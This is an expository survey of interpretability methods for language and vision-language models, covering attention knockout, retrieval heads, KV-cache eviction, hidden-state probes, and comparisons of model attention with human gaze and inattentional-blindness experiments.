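A knockout that changes the answer can also mislead, because blocking any link disturbs the computation somewhat. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore calls for controls that block other links in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models associate items with cultural identities, uses a similar control. It compares cutting the link between an item and its associated identity with cutting the link between that item and a different identity.

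In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used knockout on whole sentences of a model's reasoning. They took 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

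They compared these effects with a test that does not change attention. They had the model continue 100 times from a given sentence and 100 times from the point just before it, then compared the continuations that kept the sentence with those that replaced it with something different. The two measures agreed in direction in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because knockout measures the direct effect of one sentence on another, while the continuations also include effects that pass through the sentences between. But the low correlation is a reason not to treat either measure as the truth about what the model used.

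Bogdan and colleagues also looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have larger effects on later ones, but the average correlation was 0.22, so the weights are only a rough guide to a sentence's effect. Still, removing these heads lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random heads did.

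### Heads that retrieve information

Researchers have found a more specific role for retrieval heads, which attend from a question to the place in a long text where the answer is. To identify these heads, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, gave a model 80 questions about texts of 16,000 tokens and measured how much weight each head put on the words of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that put the most weight on those words.

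This selection relies on attention weights, so it can't show that the model needs those heads. To test that, they masked the heads (removed them from the computation) and compared the result with that of masking the same number of random heads from the same layers. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports a similar test in which models had to find a fact planted in a long, irrelevant text. All scores in the table are out of 100.

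| Source | Model | Heads masked | Normal score | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* | OLMo-2 | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* | Qwen2.5 | 58 | 100 | 58 | 100 |

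Masking retrieval heads did far more damage than masking random heads in every case. Losing 64 random heads also hurt Llama a good deal, so the comparison is needed to tell how much of the fall from 82.5 to 7.1 came from losing retrieval heads specifically rather than from losing so many heads.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) extends the finding to vision-language models. With inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, masking retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 0% when the target was an image and to 9.1% when it was text. Masking them only while the model generated its answer did much less harm than masking them from the start, so some of the retrieval happens while the model is still processing the input. A heatmap of the answer token alone would not show this earlier retrieval.

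Masking a head removes everything it does, including any work unrelated to the answer. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* reports a narrower test that blocked only particular paths through the heads and also caused substantial losses. Together with the controls, this result is strong evidence that some heads pass on the information they attend to and that the model uses it.

### Deleting tokens that have received little attention

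The key-value cache grows with the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues put it at 16 GiB for a text of 128,000 tokens. Cache eviction saves memory by permanently deleting the entries of some tokens, usually those that have received little attention. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines two of the methods that later work builds on. H2O, from 2023, adds up all the attention a token has received since it entered the cache and keeps the tokens with the highest totals. SnapKV, from 2024, counts only the attention from the last few tokens of the text, which often include the question.

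Unlike a standard model, a model with eviction keeps or discards stored information based on past attention. Eviction therefore tests whether past attention predicts what the model will need later. It also makes the model a little more like a person, who may be unable to recall something they paid no attention to at the time.

The prediction is fairly good when the model already has the question. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 128,000 tokens. The model averaged 84.8 with the full cache. With 5% of the cache, it averaged 79.6 using SnapKV and 17.0 when the researchers kept only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. SnapKV must therefore have identified many of the tokens the model went on to use.

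It does much worse when the question comes after the deletion. Ma and colleagues used four methods, including SnapKV, to cut the cache to 2,048 entries before the model saw any of eight questions about the text. With 128,000 tokens of text, the scores were between 6.9 and 10.3, compared with 69.4 for the full cache. *VarRate* (2026) reports smaller losses for SnapKV, of about 13 and 15 points, in a similar test. Moving the question without deleting anything changed the scores by less than one point, so the deletion caused the losses. *KVzip* (2025) also reports that accuracy fell significantly when a cache SnapKV had compressed for one question was reused for others.

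Delaying deletion even briefly can help. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) reports that SnapKV's average score over 16 tasks rose from 39.4 to 46.4 when it waited to delete tokens until the model had started its answer and used the attention from those first steps. *G-KV* (2025) compared successive stretches of a model's reasoning and found that the most-attended tokens differed between them, so a method that uses attention from only one stretch may delete tokens the model needs in another.

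Basu (2026), in *Transactional Attention*, uses the term "dormant tokens" for tokens that get almost no attention for a long time and are then needed, such as a password that appears once at the start of a conversation. Basu hid an eight-character code in 4,000 tokens of filler and allowed the cache to keep only 16 tokens. The code ranked 3,847th of 4,000 by total attention, and all six existing methods tested deleted it and scored 0%. A cache of 16 tokens is extremely small, and SnapKV scored 100% once it could keep 128, but H2O still scored 0% with 256. This is probably because SnapKV uses attention from the end of the text, where the question is, while H2O's totals come mostly from tokens to which the code was irrelevant.

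### When random deletion works as well

Attention is a much less useful guide when a model reasons at length. Wang and colleagues compared methods that use attention to choose which tokens to delete against random deletion. The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, with the cache cut to about a quarter of its usual size. In the "prompt protected" columns, the researchers kept all of the original question and instructions.

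| What stays in the cache | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, prompt protected | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning, prompt protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that SnapKV selects | 70.3% | 82.9% | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| The most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% | 66.5% | 88.4% |
| Random tokens | 45.9% | 87.4% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| Everything | 93.9% | 93.9% | 92.2% | 92.2% |

SnapKV did better than random deletion when the prompt was unprotected, so its attention scores helped keep some of the question. When the question was protected, selecting by those scores was no better than random deletion. Across three models and five sets of results, random deletion with a protected prompt was significantly better than existing methods in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one.

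Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A reasoning model keeps restating the results it is working with, and each head stores its own copy of every token, so a random selection usually keeps at least one copy. The model almost never retrieved a planted fact when they kept it in only one head, but almost always did when they kept it in several.

These results don't conflict with SnapKV's success on long documents. A document may state a fact only once, as in Basu's test with the code, so deleting the wrong entries can lose it permanently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a score could still help with such facts. When information is repeated, the model may not need a particular copy again, even if that token was useful earlier and received a high weight.

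### Whether value vectors improve the prediction

An attention weight leaves out the value vector, so adding value vectors should make it easier to predict what deleting a token will do. Let $z_i$ be the weighted sum of value vectors that a head computes at position $i$. Zhang and colleagues show that deleting token $j$ shifts the sum by

$$\Delta_j = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ij}}\,(z_i - v_j)$$

Removing a token from an attention head and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 shifts the head's output, which is a weighted sum of value vectors. The size of the shift depends on the token's weight and on how far its value vector is from the original sum. Even a token with a weight of 0.5 can be removed without changing that head's output if its value vector equals the sum.

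The formula also helps explain why deleting an attention sink is so harmful. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero. It adds nothing to the sum, but deleting it makes the sum ten times as large (a shift of $9z_i$), because the other tokens now share all the weight. Setting a token's value vector to zero is therefore a very different test from deleting the token.

Zhang and colleagues scored tokens by the size of this shift. The table compares their method with SnapKV and with CriticalKV, an earlier method that also uses value vectors. All three methods kept 5% of the cache for texts of 128,000 tokens.

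| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | CriticalKV | DropKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 85.4 |

DropKV recovered between 46% and 69% of the points that SnapKV lost. CriticalKV gained less than a point in two models and lost almost a point in the third. In its own tests, however, *CriticalKV* (2025) reports that adding value vectors more than halved the average loss. Value vectors contain useful information, but how much they help depends on how the method uses them.

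Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, deleted many sets of entries from the cache of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much each deletion changed the model's next-word predictions. They then tested how well different scores ranked the deletions by that change. The rank correlation was 0.45 for SnapKV's attention score, 0.53 for a score that includes value vectors, and 0.77 for their own method, which estimates how a deletion will change the final predictions. Attention weights are thus a moderate guide to the effect of deletion.

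The new method helped most when the cache was small. On a set of long-text tasks, the model scored 47.3 with the full cache. After 10% of the entries were deleted, it scored 45.8 with SnapKV and 46.6 with the new method. After 90% were deleted, it scored 29.5 with SnapKV and 41.8 with the new method. Hwang and colleagues caution that their method only preserves the predictions the model is making at the time of deletion and gives no guarantee for later ones.

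Scores from different studies are hard to compare. With SnapKV, Llama-3.1-8B kept 94% of its normal score in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but only 38% on a version of the same benchmark when Hwang and colleagues deleted 90% of the entries. Part of the difference may come from the number of entries left, which was about 6,400 in the first test (5% of 128,000 tokens) and about 1,600 in the second (10% of 16,000).

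### Why averages can fail when particular heads matter

A model may need certain heads to attend to the answer, yet raising attention in every head did nothing useful. This may be because the bias treated all heads alike, which is also why Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that averages over heads fail. Retrieval heads are also very few. If 16 heads each put half their weight on the answer and the other 1,008 each put 0.1% on it, the average is only about 0.9%.

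Ma and colleagues computed attention from a question to a long text and selected the tokens with the highest scores. When they combined keys across all heads, the selection contained the answer about as often as a random selection did. Scoring each head separately before combining the scores worked better, but still did worse than keyword search. When they used only the 16 retrieval heads, the selection contained the answer for 80.9% of questions about texts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 69.3% for keyword search.

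Attention from these heads is also useful after the model receives a question. When Ma and colleagues gave half of SnapKV's 2,048 places to tokens that the retrieval heads selected for each question, its score on the longest texts rose from 10.3 to 68.7. Part of the gain came from a compact index of the whole text, which let the model reread tokens that SnapKV had deleted. The heads could find the right tokens by matching them against the question.

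Low weights from the retrieval heads are still weak evidence that a token is unnecessary, because these heads mostly attend to words that match the question. One test uses chains of statements in which each variable takes its value from the one before, and the question mentions only the starting value. The heads selected the first statement but never all five in a chain, and Llama scored 35.8 on the longest texts. When the researchers added the missing statements to the selection, without increasing the number of tokens the model read, the score rose to 98.8.

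## Tests for information held but not reported

When someone denies having noticed a gorilla, or a model gives the wrong total for a receipt, the answer alone doesn't show whether the information was missing. Psychologists can test for it by asking an easier question or by measuring behaviour that doesn't depend on the person's own judgement of what they saw. Researchers who study models can use both methods, and they can also read the hidden states directly.

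### Forced-choice questions

In most studies of inattentional blindness, the researcher asks "Did you notice anything unusual?" and counts anyone who answers "no" as blind to the object. To ask a forced-choice question, the researcher then tells the person there was an object and has them choose between two options, such as whether it was on the left or the right, even if they have to guess. Guesses are right half the time, so if a large group of people who said "no" does better than that, at least some of them had information about the object.

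Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five such experiments online with more than 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross for a fifth of a second, near the edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said they noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6% of those 107 then correctly chose the side the line had been on. That could mean about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed, or that most of them had a faint impression of it. Each person had only one trial with the line, so the result describes the group and not any individual.

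Most people probably could not have moved their eyes to the line in a fifth of a second. If so, a gaze record would have shown no fixation on it, even though many of these people could locate it.

Some people may have said "no" although they half suspected they had seen something, so in the third experiment the researchers asked people how sure they were. Even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance, with a score equivalent to roughly 60% correct (margin of error about 52% to 66%).

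The last two experiments, in which a shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some moving squares bounced, also show how forced choice can mislead. In the fourth experiment, people counted either black or white squares, and the shape was also black or white. They missed it 87% of the time when its colour differed from that of the counted squares, but only 29% of the time when it matched. Someone who was counting white squares and saw nothing could reason that they would have noticed a white shape, and so guess black. When Nartker and colleagues switched to orange and green shapes, which people missed equally often in pilot tests, the score for colour fell from the equivalent of about 66% correct to about 52%. The score for shape was about 55%. These scores are reliably above chance because more than 2,000 people contributed to them, but the effects are very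 small. Most of the people who missed the shape probably could not have said anything useful about it.

### Cautious answers and unconscious knowledge

A correct guess after a "no" is often taken as a sign of unconscious knowledge, but the person may have seen the object faintly and been too cautious to say so. They might doubt what they saw, worry about having to identify it next, or fear that admitting they noticed it would suggest they had neglected the counting.

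Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell whether something is there from how willing they are to say so. It assumes that people receive a variable amount of evidence on each trial and say "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. If $H$ is the share of "yes" answers when the object is present and $F$ is the share when it is absent, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

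where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero for people who cannot tell the difference. The bias, $c$, is above zero when people lean towards "no".

To calculate these, Nartker and colleagues needed trials with no unexpected object, which earlier studies had generally lacked. In their fifth experiment, about 71% of people said "yes" when there was a shape and 7% did when there wasn't. That gives $z$ values of 0.55 and −1.45, so $d'$ is about 2.0 and $c$ is 0.45. An equally sensitive group with no bias would have said "yes" about 84% of the time when there was a shape. By this calculation, caution accounts for 13 of the 29 percentage points of misses.

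The researchers acknowledge that unconscious processing could produce the same scores, and they call their own view, that inattention only weakens awareness, tentative. Forced choice can't distinguish the two interpretations, because a faint conscious impression and an unconscious one would both raise the score. Under either interpretation, people took in some information about the object and still had it when they were asked. This was uncertain before these experiments. A review of earlier studies had found small samples and signs that negative results went unpublished, and the effect disappeared when the reviewers corrected for this.

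### Priming and gaze

Researchers can also test for memory of an object without asking about it. A priming test measures whether an earlier exposure changes how someone responds later, for example by making them quicker to identify a picture they have already seen. *Implicit processing during change blindness revealed with mouse-contingent and gaze-contingent displays* (Chetverikov, Kuvaldina and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies that found priming from objects even when people had not noticed them change.

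In some search experiments, people look for a target letter among other letters, and some of the arrangements repeat. People find the target faster in the repeated arrangements, and their first eye movement towards it is more accurate. Yet Ramey (2019) notes that people report little or no memory of these arrangements when asked whether they recognise them. Psychologists still dispute whether the memory that helps them search is unconscious.

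Chetverikov and colleagues used eye movements to test whether people process changes they fail to notice. They showed participants a grid of 25 invented traffic signs that flashed on and off, and on most trials one sign alternated between two versions. Participants could see only part of the grid clearly. That part followed the mouse in the first experiment, with 32 people, and followed their gaze in the second, with 24. A trial counted as a miss if the cursor or gaze stayed near the changing sign long enough for both versions to appear and then moved away. Misses occurred on 18% of trials in the first experiment and 19% in the second.

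The researchers compared trials on which people missed the change with trials on which nothing changed. In each trial without a change, they secretly picked one sign as a dummy target. People looked at the changing sign earlier than at the dummy and gave it a larger share of their fixations, but those fixations were shorter. Chetverikov and colleagues conclude that an unnoticed change attracts attention from the edge of vision but gets only shallow processing, so people seldom take in both versions during one fixation.

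Some of this pattern could arise without any hidden processing. A dummy trial has no change to find, so it usually goes on until the person happens to stare at the dummy. A trial with a change also ends when the person finds it, which removes many of the longer trials, so the remaining misses will tend to be trials on which the eyes reached the sign early. Long fixations also give people a better chance of seeing both versions and finding the change, so the fixations left among the misses would be mostly short. The researchers adjusted for trial length in some comparisons, but that doesn't remove this kind of selection. People's pupils were also wider before a miss than before the end of a dummy trial, which would be harder to explain by selection, but the difference was significant only in the first experiment.

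Neuroscience News' *Eye Movements Reveal Hidden Memories Beyond What People Report* describes a study of 145 people across five experiments by Schmidig and colleagues at Tel Aviv University. Participants watched short films that each contained a striking event, such as a mouse jumping out of a corner, and later watched them again. On the second viewing, participants' eyes moved towards the place where the event was about to happen. According to the university, some people said they didn't remember the mouse, although they had looked towards the place where it would appear.

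The comparison between the two viewings is good evidence that gaze reflects memory, because nobody could anticipate the mouse the first time. The evidence for memories that people deny is weaker. The announcement doesn't include how often people looked at the right corner while denying the memory, and an occasional glance there could be luck. One of the researchers also attributes such glances to a vague memory, which a person might reasonably report as "not sure" or "no". The study's abstract links anticipatory gaze to recollection of the event and wider pupils to a feeling of familiarity, so the gaze measure may mostly detect memories that people could report.

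In most of the studies of pictures and memory, researchers used fixations during the first viewing to predict what someone would later remember. The eye movements in the Tel Aviv study instead come after the memory has formed and are a result of it.

### How a probe works

With a model, researchers can look for the information itself. Suppose they want to know whether a model's hidden state at the word "car" holds the city where Marta parked. They write a thousand short texts, half in which she parks in Lyon and half in which she parks in Turin, and run the model on each. They save the hidden state $h$ at "car" in one layer and train a small classifier on most of these vectors:

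$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the city is Lyon, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the model. The researchers then test the probe on texts it has not seen. If it is right much more than half the time, the hidden state contains information about the city.

The standing objection is that the model may not use what the probe reads. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the first depends on the city, but every later layer responds only to the second. The probe would identify the city perfectly, but changing the first number would never change the model's answer. A large, flexible probe might also work out a property that the model never computed. Finally, a probe can learn a quirk of the examples. If the texts about Lyon happened to be longer, it might succeed by detecting length.

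A failed probe isn't conclusive either. The information may be at another position, in another layer, or in a form that this kind of classifier can't detect.

### Attention maps and hidden states as predictors of correct answers

Mann and colleagues compared probes with attention maps directly. They tested the common assumption that a vision-language model's answer is more trustworthy when its attention to the picture is sharply focused. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with 3,090 questions that were mostly about whether objects were present, how many there were and where they were.

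For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and all words of the answer to get one attention map of the picture. They measured how evenly the weight was spread and how many separate clusters the most-attended patches formed. Both measures had correlations near zero with whether the answer was correct. Given the narrow margins of error, neither could explain more than about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

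They then tried to predict whether an answer was correct from other signals. The table gives AUROCs for 1,000 questions about whether an object was in the picture. An AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
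| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the hidden state in the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Sharpness is a crude summary of an attention map, so the researchers also trained a neural network on LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers. It scored 0.725, while the probe on a single hidden state scored 0.956. Attention therefore contains some information about whether an answer is right, but in a pattern that a person looking at a heatmap would not see. The maps were averaged over heads, which hides the few heads that predict correctness well, so the network might have done better with each head's weights separately.

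The probe's advantage also varies. A linear probe on LLaVA's final hidden state reached only 0.620. Across four sets of questions and three models, the probe beat the model's own stated probability in 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma, it did worse than the stated probability on general scene questions and on questions about text in pictures. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same main figures from the same data, so it is not an independent confirmation.

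LLaVA and PaliGemma used information from the patches they attended to, since both became less accurate when the researchers hid the most-attended 30%. But the researchers do not report hiding a random 30% for comparison, so some of the loss in accuracy may come just from covering a large part of the picture.

Among 100 of LLaVA's wrong answers, about 15% came with attention focused tightly on the right object. In one case, the model attended to a chair and answered that there was no chair. Among correct answers, 22% came with scattered attention, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining. Mann and colleagues think these mismatches explain the near-zero correlations, because focus helps with some questions and is unnecessary for others. But even among questions about objects, the sharpness of attention predicted correct answers no better than guessing, so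 differences between kinds of question can't be the full explanation. The 15% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often attention was focused just as tightly on the right object when LLaVA was right.

### What a probe for correctness can show

This probe predicts whether the answer will be correct, but it doesn't detect a particular fact. It might succeed by recognising signs of a hard question, such as a cluttered picture, even if the model hasn't encoded the right answer. For a counting question, a prediction that "four" is probably wrong doesn't show whether the hidden state contains "three".

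Yes-or-no questions are a partial exception. If a probe detects that the answer "no" is wrong, the right answer must be "yes", so the hidden state and the answer together are enough to determine whether the chair is there. But the probe may be relying on the questions instead of the picture. If the correct answer to most questions about forks was "no", the probe could learn to classify a "yes" about a fork as probably wrong.

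Other researchers trained probes to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones, and these probes are better evidence that a model holds a fact it doesn't report. They tested for the number of legs directly, and they succeeded on pictures for which the model's own answers were no better than guessing.

Mann and colleagues also checked whether their models depended on the units that their probes relied on, by setting those units to zero. In LLaVA, removing the five most important units lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four answers on a 200-question test, while removing five random ones changed nothing. In Qwen2-VL, where the probe was most successful, removing the ten most important units had no effect on accuracy. This fits the objection that models may not use the information that probes detect, but doesn't prove it, because removing a random 2,000 of the 3,584 units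 in the same layer didn't lower accuracy either. The model seems to hold much the same information in many places, so removing it from one place is a poor test of whether the model uses it.

### Failing to see and failing to know

A model can also be wrong because it lacks a fact about something it has recognised. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a series of questions to separate this failure from a failure to recognise what is pictured. They gave four open models photographs of well-known people, landmarks, logos and paintings, or of plants and animals, with questions such as what country a building is in. They first removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white picture.

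To test recognition, the researchers asked whether the picture showed, for example, the Mukden Palace, and then asked the same question with three wrong names of the same kind. A model passed only if it answered "yes" to the right name and "no" to the other three. The wrong names serve the same purpose as the trials with no unexpected object in the experiments on people, which is to detect a tendency to answer "yes". A model that answered at random would pass one time in 16.

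If a model passed but had answered the original question wrongly, the researchers asked again using the person's name, replacing "What year was this actor born?" with "What year was Tom Cruise born?" A correct answer meant that the model had stored the fact but had failed to retrieve it when given the picture instead of the name.

| Outcome | People, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
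|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised it and got the fact wrong even with the name | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Recognised it and got the fact right only with the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |

The ranges cover the four models. The most common failure was usually that the model didn't know the fact, which attention to the picture could not have supplied. The cases in the last row come closest to a model holding information it doesn't report. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that offer an explanation. Models often recognise the subject of a picture only in later layers, after the layers that would normally retrieve facts about it. When the subject is named in text, the model can add those facts much earlier.

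The tests are also ambiguous. "Is this the Mukden Palace?" is easier than "What is this?" because it supplies the name and the model only has to match it. So a model may pass with a representation too coarse to retrieve any facts. The researchers accept this and treat their categories as results of particular tests, not as the true causes of each error.

They also trained probes to predict the outcomes before the model began to answer. The probes' scores run from 0 to 100, and the score expected from guessing differs by row.

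| What the probe predicted | From the last image position | From the last eight positions of the prompt | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognised the subject | 86.7 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| Whether the model would answer correctly, given that it recognised the subject | 36.0 | 62.7 | 29.6 |

Probes detected recognition more easily at the image and success more easily at the end of the prompt, where the model combines the picture with the question. Probing only one of these positions would therefore have been misleading about what the model held. Probes were poor at distinguishing facts the model didn't know from facts it had failed to retrieve, with a best average of 53.5 against 49.8 for guessing. Asking the question again with the name in it is still the only good way to tell them apart.

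### Which tests support "stored", "passed on" and "used"

A probe can support two of the three senses of "encoded", depending on where researchers apply it. If it finds the city in the vectors at "Lyon", the information is stored there. If it finds the city at "car", the information must have been passed on, because nothing in the word "car" distinguishes Lyon from Turin. The texts must be identical apart from the city, or the probe may pick up the difference from other words.

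| Test | What a positive result supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the token's own position | Stored | The probe computes the property itself or exploits a quirk of the examples |
| Probe at another position, for something only the token could supply | Passed on | The same, or other words give the property away |
| Removing or replacing the information | Used | The change disturbs something else |
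| Asking again in a different form | Stored, and used for the new question | The new question supplies part of the answer |

Mann and colleagues' probe for correctness doesn't fit neatly into the first two rows, because it doesn't test for any particular part of the input. Hiding patches belongs in the third row. It supports the claim that the models used something in those patches, but doesn't show what they used.

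Forced-choice questions belong in the last row, as do priming and gaze at test if we count a faster response or an eye movement as an answer. In each of these tests, the information has to affect what the person does. They show that someone who said "no" could still use what they had taken in, though not to answer the question they were first asked. A probe is a weaker test because it shows only that a researcher can read the information. The recognition check on the Mukden Palace is therefore closer than any probe to asking people which side the red line was on.

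## Side-by-side comparisons of human gaze and model attention

Researchers can compare gaze and attention weights by giving people and models the same text or pictures. The two sometimes agree fairly well, but the agreement depends heavily on which layers and heads the researchers choose. It is also poor evidence about what information the model used.

### Matching reading times to tokens

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people who read pairs of responses to chatbot prompts and chose the better one. Software assigned each fixation to the nearest word on the screen, with a correction for fixations that seemed to have drifted onto the wrong line. The researchers then divided each reader's total time on a word by their total time on the response.

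They then ran each response through a range of transformers. In each layer, they averaged the weights over all heads and added up the attention that each token received from every position. They summed these totals over the tokens in each word, since models often split a word into several tokens. They left out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, and rescaled the rest. For each response, they calculated the rank correlation between reading times and attention, then averaged the results.

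Some of these steps can affect the correlation. Long words tend to contain more tokens, so summing attention over tokens gives them higher totals. People also spend longer on long words (word length and total reading time had a correlation of 0.43), so word length alone may explain part of any agreement. Leaving out the start marker may remove most of a model's attention, since Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B received 71% of the attention.

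The human gaze data also has gaps. On average, readers never fixated on about half of the words. Those words get a reading time of zero, although readers may have recognised many of them while looking at the previous word.

### How the choice of layer changes the correlation

Hollenstein and Beinborn had made a similar comparison in 2021, using English texts. They found that reading times correlated strongly with gradients, which measure how sensitive a model is to each word, but not with attention weights.

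Later studies found that how closely attention matches human gaze depends on which attention weights researchers use. In *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, Morger, Brandl and colleagues report strong correlations with human gaze in German, Dutch, English and Russian for gradients, first-layer attention and attention flow, which treats weights as pipe capacities. *Every word counts* (2022) compared first-layer attention with the reading times of native speakers of 13 languages.

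*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Eberle, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) compares model attention with the gaze of people who read texts either to judge their sentiment or to find relations between the things they mention. Averaged attention in the last layer correlated with gaze weakly or not at all. Attention flow correlated with gaze about as strongly as the E-Z Reader, a cognitive model built to predict eye movements in reading.

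Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared attention with gaze at every layer. The first layer agreed best with gaze in models that attend in both directions, such as BERT, while the middle and upper layers usually agreed best in models that attend only to earlier tokens, such as Llama. The researchers then compared the models using the layer with the highest correlation in each, which makes every model look more humanlike than a layer chosen in advance would.

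Attention in BERT and similar models matched gaze better than attention in Llama and similar models. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that this is because attending in both directions is more like human reading. The way they added up the attention each token received could also explain the difference. In a 50-token response, the first token can receive attention from all 50 positions in Llama, but the last can receive it only from itself. Readers have no such reason to favour the start of a text, so the sums could match gaze poorly even if each position attended to sensible words.

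Attention in better models did not match human gaze more closely. Llama 3 and 3.1 had lower correlations with gaze than Llama 2, and the base version of Llama 3.1 generally had higher ones than the version trained to follow instructions. A close match with human gaze is therefore not a reliable sign that a model processes text well.

### Looking with a goal

People look at different parts of a picture depending on what they want to know. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the same is true of two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The study used 4,887 photographs and existing records of human gaze. Ten people had searched the photographs for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had viewed them freely to prepare for a memory test.

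Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked them to list the points they would look at. The table shows the average correlation between a map of those points and a map of human fixations on the same photograph.

| Model and instruction | Object present: people searching | Object present: people viewing freely | Object absent: people searching | Object absent: people viewing freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
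| Qwen, search | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, remember | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, search | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, remember | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The models always agreed best with people who had the same goal. When the object was present, the models were instructed to point to it, so a high correlation there mainly shows that they could find it. The results for absent objects are more interesting because the models had to infer where the object was likely to be. For these searches, a network that other researchers had trained on human fixations reached 0.54, compared with 0.45 and 0.40 for the two models, which had no such training.

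But these points are answers to a question about where to look, not records of what the models attended to. Qwen often answered that the object was absent and only then listed places where it might have been. In the search task, the order of the points matched the order of human fixations barely better than a random order did.

Zhang also made maps from the attention weights. For the search task, Zhang took the weights from the object's name in the prompt to each patch of the photograph and subtracted the weights from the rest of the prompt. Zhang counted heads that concentrated on a few places more heavily and excluded two corners that acted as attention sinks. The maps agreed with human gaze less well than the listed points did, but they still agreed better with people who had the same goal than with others.

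Instructions can therefore shift attention weights in a humanlike way. The result doesn't show that the models' attention is humanlike in general, because Zhang had chosen the layers that best matched human gaze on 54 other photographs. For the memory task, no broad band of layers matched gaze even on those photographs, so the attention maps came from a single layer.

### Why a humanlike map can be unfaithful

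People are likely to find a heatmap plausible if it resembles human gaze, but it is faithful only if it shows what produced the model's output. A model may not use the same evidence as a person. To decide whether a short biography describes a surgeon or a physician, a person would probably look at words about operations. The models that Pruthi and colleagues trained relied on words about gender, so a faithful heatmap would look strange to people, and one that matched human gaze would be wrong about those models.

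Eberle and colleagues found evidence of this gap in an input-reduction test, which measures how well a model does its task given only the words that a map ranks highest. Maps that concentrated on a few words were better at identifying the words that decided the answer, even though they resembled human gaze less. People have to read most of a sentence to understand it, so they fixate on many words that don't affect the answer.

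Agreement with human gaze in the first layer is especially weak evidence. The first layer computes its weights from the tokens and their positions alone, before any information has moved between them. If those weights match reading times, the match must come from the words themselves or their order, such as how long or rare the words are. It can't show that the model encoded a particular word as important to what this text says.

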